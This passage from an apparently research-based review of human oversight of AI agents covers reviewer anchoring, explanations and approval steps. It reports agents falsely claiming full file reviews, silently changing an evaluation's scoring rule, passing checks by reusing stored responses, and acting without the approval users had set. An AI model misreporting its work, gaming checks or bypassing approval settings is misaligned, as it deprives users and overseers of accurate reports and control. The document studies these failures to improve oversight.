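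In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by setting the tasks themselves. They asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files, and checked the logs to see which files the agents had opened. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent never opened at least one of the files. In 53% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, in 28% it didn't mention the gap, and in 20% it admitted it. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

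Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so their rates shouldn't be applied to everyday work. Their results still show that a reviewer can't take a statement such as "I checked all the files" as evidence that the agent did so. Software can check such statements against the log. Yang and colleagues built a detector that found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model found only 60% when they just asked it to look for them.

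### Choices that never reach the user

A report can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out a decision that the user would have wanted to make. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes an evaluation's scoring rule from accepting only exact matches to accepting answers with a similar meaning. The software still runs and passes its tests, but the score now measures something else.

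Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentMonBench, to test whether language models can find such decisions and bring them to a user's attention. It has three sets of 100 examples. In one, they deleted requirements from a task description, and the model has to find choices in the code that the description no longer specifies. In another, they changed the code so that it no longer matches its documentation but still passes the existing tests. The third uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had decided, and gives the model only the record from before the objection.

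For the real sessions, they defined the decisions that an agent must disclose as including those that break an explicit constraint, change the meaning of the task, risk substantial rework, or would probably have led the user to choose differently. In the backup example, the agent would have to disclose its decision to select files by age, since the engineer would have chosen another rule after learning what the July copy was for.

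The eight models did only moderately well. On the real sessions, the best score for identifying the decision was 0.52 out of 1, and every model failed to cite any of the correct evidence in at least 39 of the 100 sessions. When Sun and colleagues organised the record into linked groups of requests, actions and responses, the average score for identifying the decision rose from about 0.42 to 0.47, and seven of the eight models improved. This modest gain resembles the ledger's, but here the readers were models, and Sun and colleagues didn't test whether people would make better decisions with the results. Every real session ended in an objection, so the benchmark leaves out choices that users never discovered.

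The researchers added this kind of review to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in five research tasks. In one, Codex's checks of an outside service passed because it reused stored responses instead of contacting the service. In another, a new method beat the baseline, but the two had unequal search budgets. Codex disclosed all five problems with the added review and none without it. These examples are too few to give a success rate, but they show how a user can receive passing checks or a better score without the information needed to interpret them.

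Sometimes no approval request appears, even when the user has asked for one. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval", and they found no way to prevent this short of blocking the tool. ChatGPT's agent mode controls a remote browser, for which it had no permission settings, and it opened Gmail there without the approval that the ordinary chat mode required. These products may have changed since, and an unsent draft does little harm. But a user who has chosen "Needs approval" and sees no request will reasonably assume that the agent has done nothing that requires approval.

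## Why plausible plans and results pass inspection

A reviewer can have every relevant fact on the screen and still miss the fault. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) gives an example in which a programmer wants a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. A language model writes an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if the function's answer is wrong.

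If the answer is "yes", the assertion requires the list to contain two numbers, `i` and `j`, whose difference is below the threshold. The condition `if i != j`, which looks like a sensible precaution against comparing a number with itself, compares values rather than positions in the list, so it also skips separate entries that are equal. For a list of two fives, the correct answer, "yes", would therefore raise an error. The assertion also checks nothing when the answer is "no".

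Kaufman and Murali asked 86 Python programmers to judge ten assertions each, shown beside the function and its description. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They had some ability to tell the two apart, but were about equally confident in both judgements. In a follow-up, ten developers thought aloud and often compared each clause of the assertion with the description. This method misses a clause that corresponds to something in the description but gets it slightly wrong. The engineer in the backup example similarly compared the command with the plan and found that they matched.

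### What a check costs

People who accept an AI's mistakes may be saving effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it. A simple version of this argument is that a check is worth making when

*p × q × L > c*

where *p* is the chance that the proposal is wrong, *q* is the chance that the check would reveal the fault, *L* is the loss it would prevent, and *c* is the effort. Suppose the engineer thinks that one plan in fifty is wrong, that a careful check would find half of the faults, and that a fault takes five hours to repair. The check is then worth three minutes. If it takes twenty, skipping it is reasonable on these estimates, though the estimates themselves may be badly wrong, as they would be for the July backup.

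Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested one. It was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, this path ran through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

The highlighted path made no clear difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest, a 50-by-50 grid that was laborious to solve unaided, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Written directions ("left, up, right") didn't help, because they were hard to follow through the maze. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to fifty cents also made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions. When the path changed colour where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion,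 but only fifteen people saw this version.

These results are evidence against the idea that people inevitably defer to machines. But they come from an unusually favourable case, because the explanation always exposed the mistake and nobody needed expertise to see it.

### Explanations that persuade

Other explanations make an answer more convincing without making it any easier to check. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people either to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer questions from a law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The explanations highlighted words or sentences that supported the AI's verdict on a review, or gave a short argument for its answer to a test question.

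People who saw explanations did no better than people who saw only the AI's suggestion and its confidence. On beer reviews, for instance, they were 88% accurate with explanations and 89% without. Explanations generally made people more likely to accept the suggestion, whether it was right or wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception, because explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, which may have taught them to rely on the AI less.

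*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) offers an explanation for the difference between the mazes and the reviews. A path through a maze is hard to find but quick to check, so a person can use it to verify the answer. Highlighted words show what influenced the AI, but the reader still has to read the whole review to know whether the verdict is right. In the inequality, the path lowers *c* and raises *q*, while the highlighted words may only lower the reader's estimate of *p*.

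Fok sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation made verification possible. In all five cases where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 clearly showed such a gain. However, Fok classified the studies after their results were known, and whether an explanation "enables verification" is partly a matter of judgement.

An explanation can also make it easy to check a claim that doesn't settle whether to approve the plan. If the agent explains that the backup files are more than ninety days old, the engineer can confirm their age in seconds, but checking whether the company can do without them is no easier.

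Later experiments with language models are less encouraging than the maze experiments. Kaufman and Murali added a written comment to most of their assertions and found no overall benefit. Programmers were less accurate with poor comments than with good ones, yet poor comments raised their confidence from 3.99 out of 5 without a comment to 4.25.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several kinds of explanation on difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Their participants had enough schooling to follow an argument but mostly could not solve the problems. Each judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, with 25 people assigned to each kind of explanation. The reported scores imply these acceptance rates:

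| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

People judged answers correctly 60.4% of the time whether they saw the two-sided explanation or the full reasoning. This doesn't quite support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided explanation really helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers, whereas those who saw both sides rejected more wrong ones. The two-sided version is therefore preferable where an unsafe approval does more harm than a false refusal. But it reduced acceptance of wrong answers by only six percentage points compared with no explanation, which could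 easily be chance with so few people.

### Judging an agent by its process

An agent's trace also explains its answer, and checking the trace can take longer than doing the task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) examined how people cope with this in three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser for its user and lists its actions alongside screenshots.

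One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

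Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. A citation display gave a written answer with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family would bring no guests.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
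|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable or resembled what they would have done. The aquarium task shows why a reasonable process is weak evidence that the answer is correct. Looking up the prices, multiplying by four visits and comparing the totals is the right procedure whether the agent found the youth price or made it up. A flowchart shows the procedure, which is probably fine, but can hide the step that failed.

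The specification seems better at directing attention to such steps, but the comparison can't establish this because each display had its own three tasks, which may account for some of the difference. Participants also found the specification hard to relate to what the agent had done and went back to the full trace more often.

For the last study, the researchers combined the specification with the trace and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard display, and half the answers were wrong. The new interface reduced the average time to identify a wrong answer from 271 seconds to 230. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't consider a meaningful improvement. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the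 new interface and 3.6 with the standard display.

Going by the reported figures, participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, two of which they had rejected with the standard display. So the new display didn't help these participants catch more errors. With twelve people, the time saving could be due to chance, and the evidence that confidence rose is only slightly stronger.

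The green tick beside each completed requirement may be one reason for the extra confidence. The researchers added the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick if the trace recorded it as met, even when it wasn't. Reviewers could easily mistake the ticks for an independent check. The experiment may also understate the interface's effect, because participants could use a browser and many did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make this effort in everyday life.

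### Checks that miss the fault

Reviewers who make an effort to check can still miss a fault if their check couldn't reveal it. Dissanayake and colleagues followed up their interviews with an experiment in which 36 programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied automatic tests in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the tests. The researchers warned the programmers in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

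Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 usable tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Very few had relied on the supplied tests alone:

| How far the review got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
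| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without this kind of targeted check. The largest drop was from running any check to running a relevant one. In many tasks, participants only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code.

In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. The supplied example didn't expose this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero. To choose that test, a programmer has to suspect that the agent mishandled refunds. Programmers with more Python skill fixed more defects, but even some people whose tests revealed the error didn't recognise it.

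Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three. They fixed 18 of 35 silent defects in the later tasks, up from 10 of 36 in the first three. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they chose relevant checks more often and interpreted the results better. Feedback may have helped, although they had also had more practice.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the defective task came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues interpret this as renewed care fading quickly, but call the evidence only suggestive because those 11 tasks came from six participants.

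Fading care alone doesn't explain the 9% rate. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, so if they had only returned to their usual level of care, the rate should have been near 39%. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after an adjustment for difficulty, but with so few participants it could still be mostly chance.

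The overall success rate may not carry over to ordinary work either. The tasks were short exercises with planted defects, and one participant said they felt low-stakes. But four of the six began with faulty code, which should have given participants more reason for suspicion than ordinary work usually does.

### Editing the plan first

If finished work is hard to judge, it might help to involve people earlier, while they can still change the plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and a simulated assistant based on GPT-3.5, a much older model than today's agents use. The assistant handled six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action as the assistant carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

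The researchers chose three tasks with good plans and three with flawed ones. In one of the flawed cases, the user wanted two currency transactions, and the agent's plan put both into a single step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it would leave out the second transaction. The tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan looks fine to anyone who doesn't keep it in mind.

In a study by He and colleagues, trust counted as calibrated when a participant trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. The average score was 50% or 51% in all four groups, about what people would get by trusting every plan. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan. Letting people edit the plans didn't make them significantly better at telling good plans from flawed ones.

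This score depends on the researchers' ratings of the plans, which didn't always predict the outcome. They rated the credit card plan as flawed, yet it led to the correct result 78% of the time when the agent ran without user involvement. The plan for a trip to Japan got full marks, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request, and only 6% of unattended runs succeeded. Letting people intervene during execution raised this to 23%. Trusting a flawed plan was therefore sometimes reasonable, and approving a good one gave little protection against later mistakes.

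Editing slightly improved the currency plan, from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale, but made all three good plans worse. In an alarm-setting task, the success rate fell from 95% to 75% when people edited the plan and left the execution to the agent. Participants who could edit also reported a heavier workload and less confidence in their plans, and were no better at spotting the bad ones. One of them found the planning difficult and mostly kept the agent's default plans because "they looked fine".

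## How the agent's suggestion anchors the reviewer

A plan can look fine partly because it is the only one the reviewer has seen. Anchoring is the influence of what a person sees first on their later judgments. Psychologists have studied it for fifty years, mostly with numbers.

### Two accounts of anchoring

In the standard anchoring experiment, people first say whether a quantity is larger or smaller than some number, the anchor, and then estimate the quantity. Those shown a high anchor give higher estimates than those shown a low one. The textbook chapter *Anchoring effect* describes this as one of the most robust findings in psychology and says twenty participants are enough to show it in a classroom.

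Tversky and Kahneman, who introduced the idea in 1974, thought that people start at the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too soon, at the first figure that seems plausible. An engineer who moves the agent's cutoff from 90 days to 120 has adjusted in this way, but not far enough to spare the July copy.

Other psychologists attribute anchoring to selective search. To decide whether the anchor could be right, people recall facts that support it, and those facts are still on their minds when they make their own judgement. An engineer wondering whether the old backups can be deleted remembers that nobody has restored a summer file in months and that the disk has filled up before. Both facts may be true, but it doesn't occur to the engineer that the nightly files depend on the July copy, because that isn't a reason to delete anything.

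The two accounts suggest different remedies. A reviewer who stops adjusting too soon should do better with more effort or a larger reward for accuracy. But if the reviewer's evidence is one-sided, thinking for longer may only make them surer, unless something prompts them to look for reasons against the proposal. Selective search also seems to fit approval steps better, since most commands don't lie on a scale that a reviewer could adjust along. Both processes may well occur in the same person.

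### Measuring the pull

Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, worked out how to measure the effect. They first asked a calibration group to estimate various quantities without any anchor. They then took a low and a high anchor for each quantity, at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's estimates, and gave the anchors to other people. The anchoring index compares how far the estimates moved with how far apart the anchors were:

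*index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)*

One of their questions was about the length of the Mississippi River, with anchors of 70 and 2,000 miles. *What have I just done?*, a later paper on anchoring, uses this question as its example. Suppose the median estimate is 300 miles after the low anchor and 1,500 after the high one. The index is the 1,200-mile gap between the estimates divided by the 1,930-mile gap between the anchors, or 0.62. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors.

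*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports both extremes in a language model. The median index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions to which the model had an answer. On questions about invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, meaning the model roughly repeated the anchor. People usually fall in between, because they anchor even when they know something about the subject. Most reviewers have this kind of partial knowledge, like the engineer who knows a good deal about backups but not how this company schedules them.

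An approval is a choice, so it needs a different measure. A simple one is the difference between two shares:

*pull = share choosing an option when it is suggested − share choosing it when it is not*

If 60 of 100 engineers delete the old backups when an agent suggests it, and 25 of 100 do so when they plan for themselves, the pull is 0.35. The pull doesn't measure harm, because if deleting the backups had been the best option, the suggestion would have led 35 more engineers to the right choice. To measure harmful anchoring, an experimenter has to suggest an option known to be poor.

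### Thirty pilots and a gap between two storms

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports such a test with thirty experienced airline pilots. Each pilot had to decide what an aircraft already in the air should do about bad weather ahead. After training, the pilots worked through four cases in the same order while thinking aloud.

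The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three designs. In the first, the pilot sketched a route on a map by clicking navigation points in order, and the computer filled in fuel, arrival time and recommended altitudes. In the second, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route that met them. The third had both tools, but when the case opened, the map already showed a suggested route that avoided all the turbulence and precipitation in the forecast.

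Case 3 was the one in which the computer suggested a poor route. The aircraft was two minutes into a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered over a large area. Some reached 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. The computer suggested an eastern route that ran between two severe storms and passed extremely close to the forecast position of an intense one.

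The program could not represent uncertainty in a forecast. It counted a forecast gap between two storms as safe, although summer storms in Texas are volatile and the two could have merged. A western route was better, and the same program would produce it if a pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and light precipitation.

| Design | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
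|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Setting limits and asking for a route | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Route suggested at once | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Comparing the first and last groups gives a pull of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. This estimate is uncertain because each group had only ten pilots. If the design had made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about 30% of the time. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the same study, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route, which is correct but means four pilots instead of one.

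The results also don't show that suggesting a route at once is worse than supplying one on request, since those two groups differ by a single pilot. Pilots who asked for a route without turbulence or precipitation got the same eastern route.

Case 1 is better evidence that suggestions change what people choose. Eighteen of the twenty pilots who could get a route from the computer took the one it offered, while two of the ten who sketched chose that route, a pull of 0.7. The difference is very unlikely to be chance. Part of it may be convenience, because a pilot who sketches has many nearby paths to choose from and won't often draw exactly the computer's. But six of the ten sketching pilots stayed farther north of the storm, which suggests they were more worried about it. All of these routes were acceptable, so nobody in Case 1 made a mistake by following the computer.

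In Case 2, the computer's route was better than the one many pilots found themselves. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, into headwinds that three of them hadn't looked up, and used about 3% more fuel. All ten pilots who were given a suggestion at the outset went north. Removing the suggestion would have protected some pilots in Case 3 but led others to use more time and fuel in Case 2.

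### What the pilots said as they searched

In Case 3, nine out of ten pilots who received the poor suggestion worked out at least one route in another direction, more than in either of the other groups. Their mistake was in how they compared the routes.

Several pilots looked at the suggested eastern route, then generated a western one. They checked the western route for turbulence, found a moderate amount at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, and ruled it out. Seeing no other option, they went back to the eastern route. They had rejected the better route for one fault without considering whether the suggested route had a worse one. One pilot who did this said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western route to the plan he had just selected.

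Layton and colleagues think that calling this "overreliance" explains very little, and they find a more specific cause in Case 1. Pilots who sketched their own route had to pick each leg, so they zoomed in on the map at the point where they could turn south and saw how close the storm was. Some then wondered aloud what would happen if it moved. Nearly all the pilots with a computer-generated route looked at it on the national map, where the line cleared the storm. These pilots, and those who accepted the suggestion in Case 3, said little or nothing about the possibility that the forecast might be wrong.

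This is close to the selective search account, except that the pilots in Case 3 seem mainly to have held the eastern route's rival to a stricter standard, rather than collecting reasons in favour of the eastern route. An engineer could do the same with the backups by rejecting cheaper storage because it costs money each month, then returning to the deletion without asking what harm it might do.

Think-aloud records capture only what people say, so a pilot may have doubted the forecast silently. Sketching did not guarantee a good decision either. The one sketching pilot who chose the eastern route did so without any suggestion. He picked whichever next leg looked clearest and never compared the two directions as a whole, and in the debriefing he too preferred the western route. Another sketching pilot flew east around the entire storm, using 24% more fuel than the western route required.

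Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, drew on both groups and concluded that a suggestion early in a person's work on a problem can influence how they assess the situation, as well as how they evaluate the alternatives. If so, asking a reviewer afterwards to consider other options may not be enough, because the suggestion will already have influenced the understanding of the problem that the reviewer uses to judge them.

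The repeat with dispatchers makes it less likely that the effect was peculiar to pilots. However, the experiment was identical, so the evidence about bad suggestions still comes mainly from one route through one set of storms. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of 32 professional pilots, adds some support from a different design. Software that supported the pilots continuously while they worked helped them think beyond the limits of the system, and in their comments they preferred help with gathering information to ready-made recommendations.

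### Deferring to a better judge

People can follow a suggestion for good reasons. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the engineer picks the right one 70% of the time, the agent does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, which is the agent in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of all cases and the engineer in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. An engineer who sides with the agent whenever they disagree is therefore correct in about four out of five of those cases.

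An engineer who follows this policy will sometimes give up a correct judgement for a wrong one. An experimenter who looked only at the cases where the agent was wrong would see this every time and might call it anchoring or automation bias. The policy is poor only if the engineer has reason to think that this case is different. An engineer who knows that the company makes full copies twice a year has such a reason, because the agent's average record includes few cases that depend on that fact.

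Deference to the computer may explain some of the pilots' choices, because the cases came in a fixed order and pilots with automatic suggestions had seen two sensible routes before the poor one. Deference is a less natural explanation for the pilot who chose the eastern route but preferred the western one minutes later. If he had thought the computer knew better, he would have had little reason to disagree with it in the debriefing, unless the debriefing changed his mind.

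### The price of overruling a recommendation

A reviewer may also approve an action despite being convinced that the agent is wrong, because being wrong along with the agent is safer than being wrong alone. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this as an extra penalty for being wrong after going against a recommendation. Its examples are a judge who hesitates to release a defendant when an algorithm recommends jail, and a doctor who orders a test for fear of ignoring an algorithm's advice and missing a diagnosis.

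Applied to an approval step, the model starts with two costs. Let *F* be the cost of a false refusal and *U* the cost of an unsafe approval. If the reviewer puts the probability of harm at *p*, approving has an expected cost of *pU* and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. The reviewer should refuse when *p* is greater than

*F ÷ (F + U)*

Now suppose that the agent recommends going ahead, and that the reviewer pays a personal price *B* for refusing an action that turns out to have been fine. A manager may ask why the job is late, for example. The reviewer now refuses only when *p* is greater than

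*(F + B) ÷ (F + B + U)*

If a false refusal loses the company one hour and an unsafe approval loses it nineteen, the reviewer should refuse at any risk above 5%. If the reviewer also faces a personal penalty for a false refusal, equivalent to four lost hours, the threshold rises to 5 ÷ 24, or about 21%. An engineer who sees a 10% chance that the deletion will ruin the backups would refuse if only the company's losses mattered, but with the penalty approves at the same estimate of the risk.

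The distortion can also make a reviewer too cautious. Suppose an automated check recommends refusal, and a reviewer who approves anyway faces a personal penalty of twenty hours if the action does harm. The threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 19 + 20), or 2.5%, and the reviewer blocks harmless actions that deserved approval.

In either case, the organisation loses the reviewer's own knowledge, which was the reason for asking a person. McLaughlin and Spiess show that it can help if the algorithm sometimes withholds its recommendation when it is unsure, because the reviewer then has nothing to overrule. Their result is theoretical, and they don't measure how serious the personal consequences of overruling a recommendation are in any workplace. But they cite research by Albright, which found that recommendations change how judges weigh risks in bail decisions.

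Reviewers may be reluctant to go against a recommendation even when no manager would blame them for a mistake. People tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and they judge both against a reference point. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if the recommendation sets that point, a mistake made against it hurts more than the same mistake made in agreement with it, even when nobody else will ever know. Protecting reviewers from blame would therefore remove only part of the effect. Blame probably mattered little to the pilots, who were volunteers in a simulation. The researchers who ran it had told those with an automatic suggestion that they could accept it, keep the original route or develop their own.

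### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Anchoring, deference and fear of blame can all produce the same pull of 0.3, but they respond differently to changes in the situation:

| Change | If anchoring causes the pull | If deference causes it | If fear of blame causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People see a random draw pick the suggestion | The pull remains | It disappears | It mostly disappears |
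| People learn that the adviser is often wrong | It falls little | It falls a lot | It remains if managers still expect compliance |
| Nobody can trace the decision to the person | It remains | It remains | It disappears |
| People privately state the risk before choosing | The stated risk shifts with the suggestion | The stated risk shifts with the suggestion | The stated risk stays the same, but the choice shifts |

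These predictions assume that only one of the three is at work, but a real reviewer may be subject to all of them. Another test is to vary when the reviewer sees the advice. A reviewer who decides before seeing it should be less anchored by it, but would still have the same reasons to defer to it afterwards.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) shows how to vary an adviser's record. In one of its experiments, which 401 people completed, the adviser was either another participant or a language model, and the decision-makers didn't know which. The adviser argued for the correct answer in all four opening rounds or in only two, before a final round. If people followed advisers with the weaker record as often as those with the perfect one in the final round, deference to the record couldn't be the reason. But people might also follow a bad adviser because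 it argued well, which is neither anchoring nor deference to its record.

To defer sensibly, people need to know how often the adviser is right, and they may not work this out on their own. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) tested how people change their beliefs after an AI's recommendation. Participants received no explicit feedback and as a group showed no sign of learning over time. Approval steps rarely give feedback either, so a reviewer who defers to an agent may be following a reasonable policy while guessing at the agent's accuracy.

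### Recent experiments with AI advice

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured the pull of an AI's estimates on 28 trained pathology experts. The AI was an image detector, not a language model. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of twenty tissue images were tumour cells, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's figure on the screen. Researchers on advice often measure its influence by how far a person moves towards it:

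*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight in this experiment was about 0.5, and the AI had more influence when the experts were short of time. Rosbach and colleagues call this a moderate anchoring effect. They also note that a weight of 0.5 is generally a rational response to independent, well-meant advice, although people typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3. The experts' estimates became more accurate overall with the AI's help. The average weight is therefore as consistent with sensible deference as with anchoring.

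The method may also exaggerate the effect. Rosbach and colleagues used absolute distances in the measure to keep every value between 0 and 1, so moving away from the advice also raises the score. An expert who goes from 20% to 10% after seeing the AI's 40% scores 10 ÷ (30 + 10), or 0.25, despite moving away from the AI's figure. In a separate regression that avoids this problem, the AI's figure still had a clear influence. But no group estimated the images twice without the AI. A second look may on its own bring an expert closer to the truth, and so closer to an accurate AI's figure.

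More worryingly, in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had started on the correct side of a 25% threshold, which matters for DNA sequencing, moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI figure. The rate must have been higher among the cases where this error was possible, because the 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. Some experts would probably have crossed the threshold on a second look anyway, so the AI didn't necessarily cause all of these errors.

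Language models seem to influence people similarly on tasks without a clear right answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) observed anchoring when crowdworkers saw a model's suggestions while labelling deliberately ambiguous material. The paper acknowledges that crowdworkers may be especially easy to influence and that people who know the subject might resist more. Ambiguity should also make anchoring stronger, because people with no answer of their own may fall back on the suggestion, as the language model did when it returned the anchor.

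*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) compares an AI with a human expert, though it tests predictions rather than advice. People decided whether to give up a guaranteed reward in several scenarios, some of which included a prediction of what they would choose. They gave it up in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% with an AI's prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's. The pull was 0.16 for the AI and 0.26 for the expert. Giving up the reward can make sense here to someone who believes the predictor is accurate, so the result probably reflects faith in the predictor more than anchoring. It also doesn't support the idea that people yield to machines more readily than to other people.

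One large experiment found that people preferred an AI's advice to another person's, but neither kind of advice changed what they did. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), the 572 people in the final sample decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 in real money between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

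This result counts against the idea that any advice from an AI will move people, but the task differed from an approval step in ways that probably reduced the advice's influence. People know better than any adviser how much money they want to keep, so they had little reason to defer. They also had a conversation, which may not have begun with a specific figure. An agent that asks for approval has often read files that the reviewer hasn't, and begins with a finished proposal.

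## What training and expertise change

Training can mean skill in the task, familiarity with the tool, or instruction about the mistakes people make with machines. An engineer who reviews an agent's commands might know a great deal about backups, might have used the agent every day for a year, or might have taken a course on automation bias. A reviewer can have any one of these without the others, and each has a different effect on how many bad proposals the reviewer catches.

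### Skill in the task

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of the silent defects (those that passed the supplied tests), intermediate programmers 39.1%, and advanced programmers 57.1%. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, and each had two tasks with a silent defect, so their percentages amount to about 2 defects out of 12 and 8 out of 14. The correlation between skill and success was 0.34, which is only narrowly statistically significant.

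The less experienced programmers were no less confident than the others. One participant, who understood the expected output but "not all of the implementation", accepted the agent's code after running the tests. A beginner using an agent can submit code they could not have written or evaluated, and be as confident in it as an expert would be.

Radiologists show a similar pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

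| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

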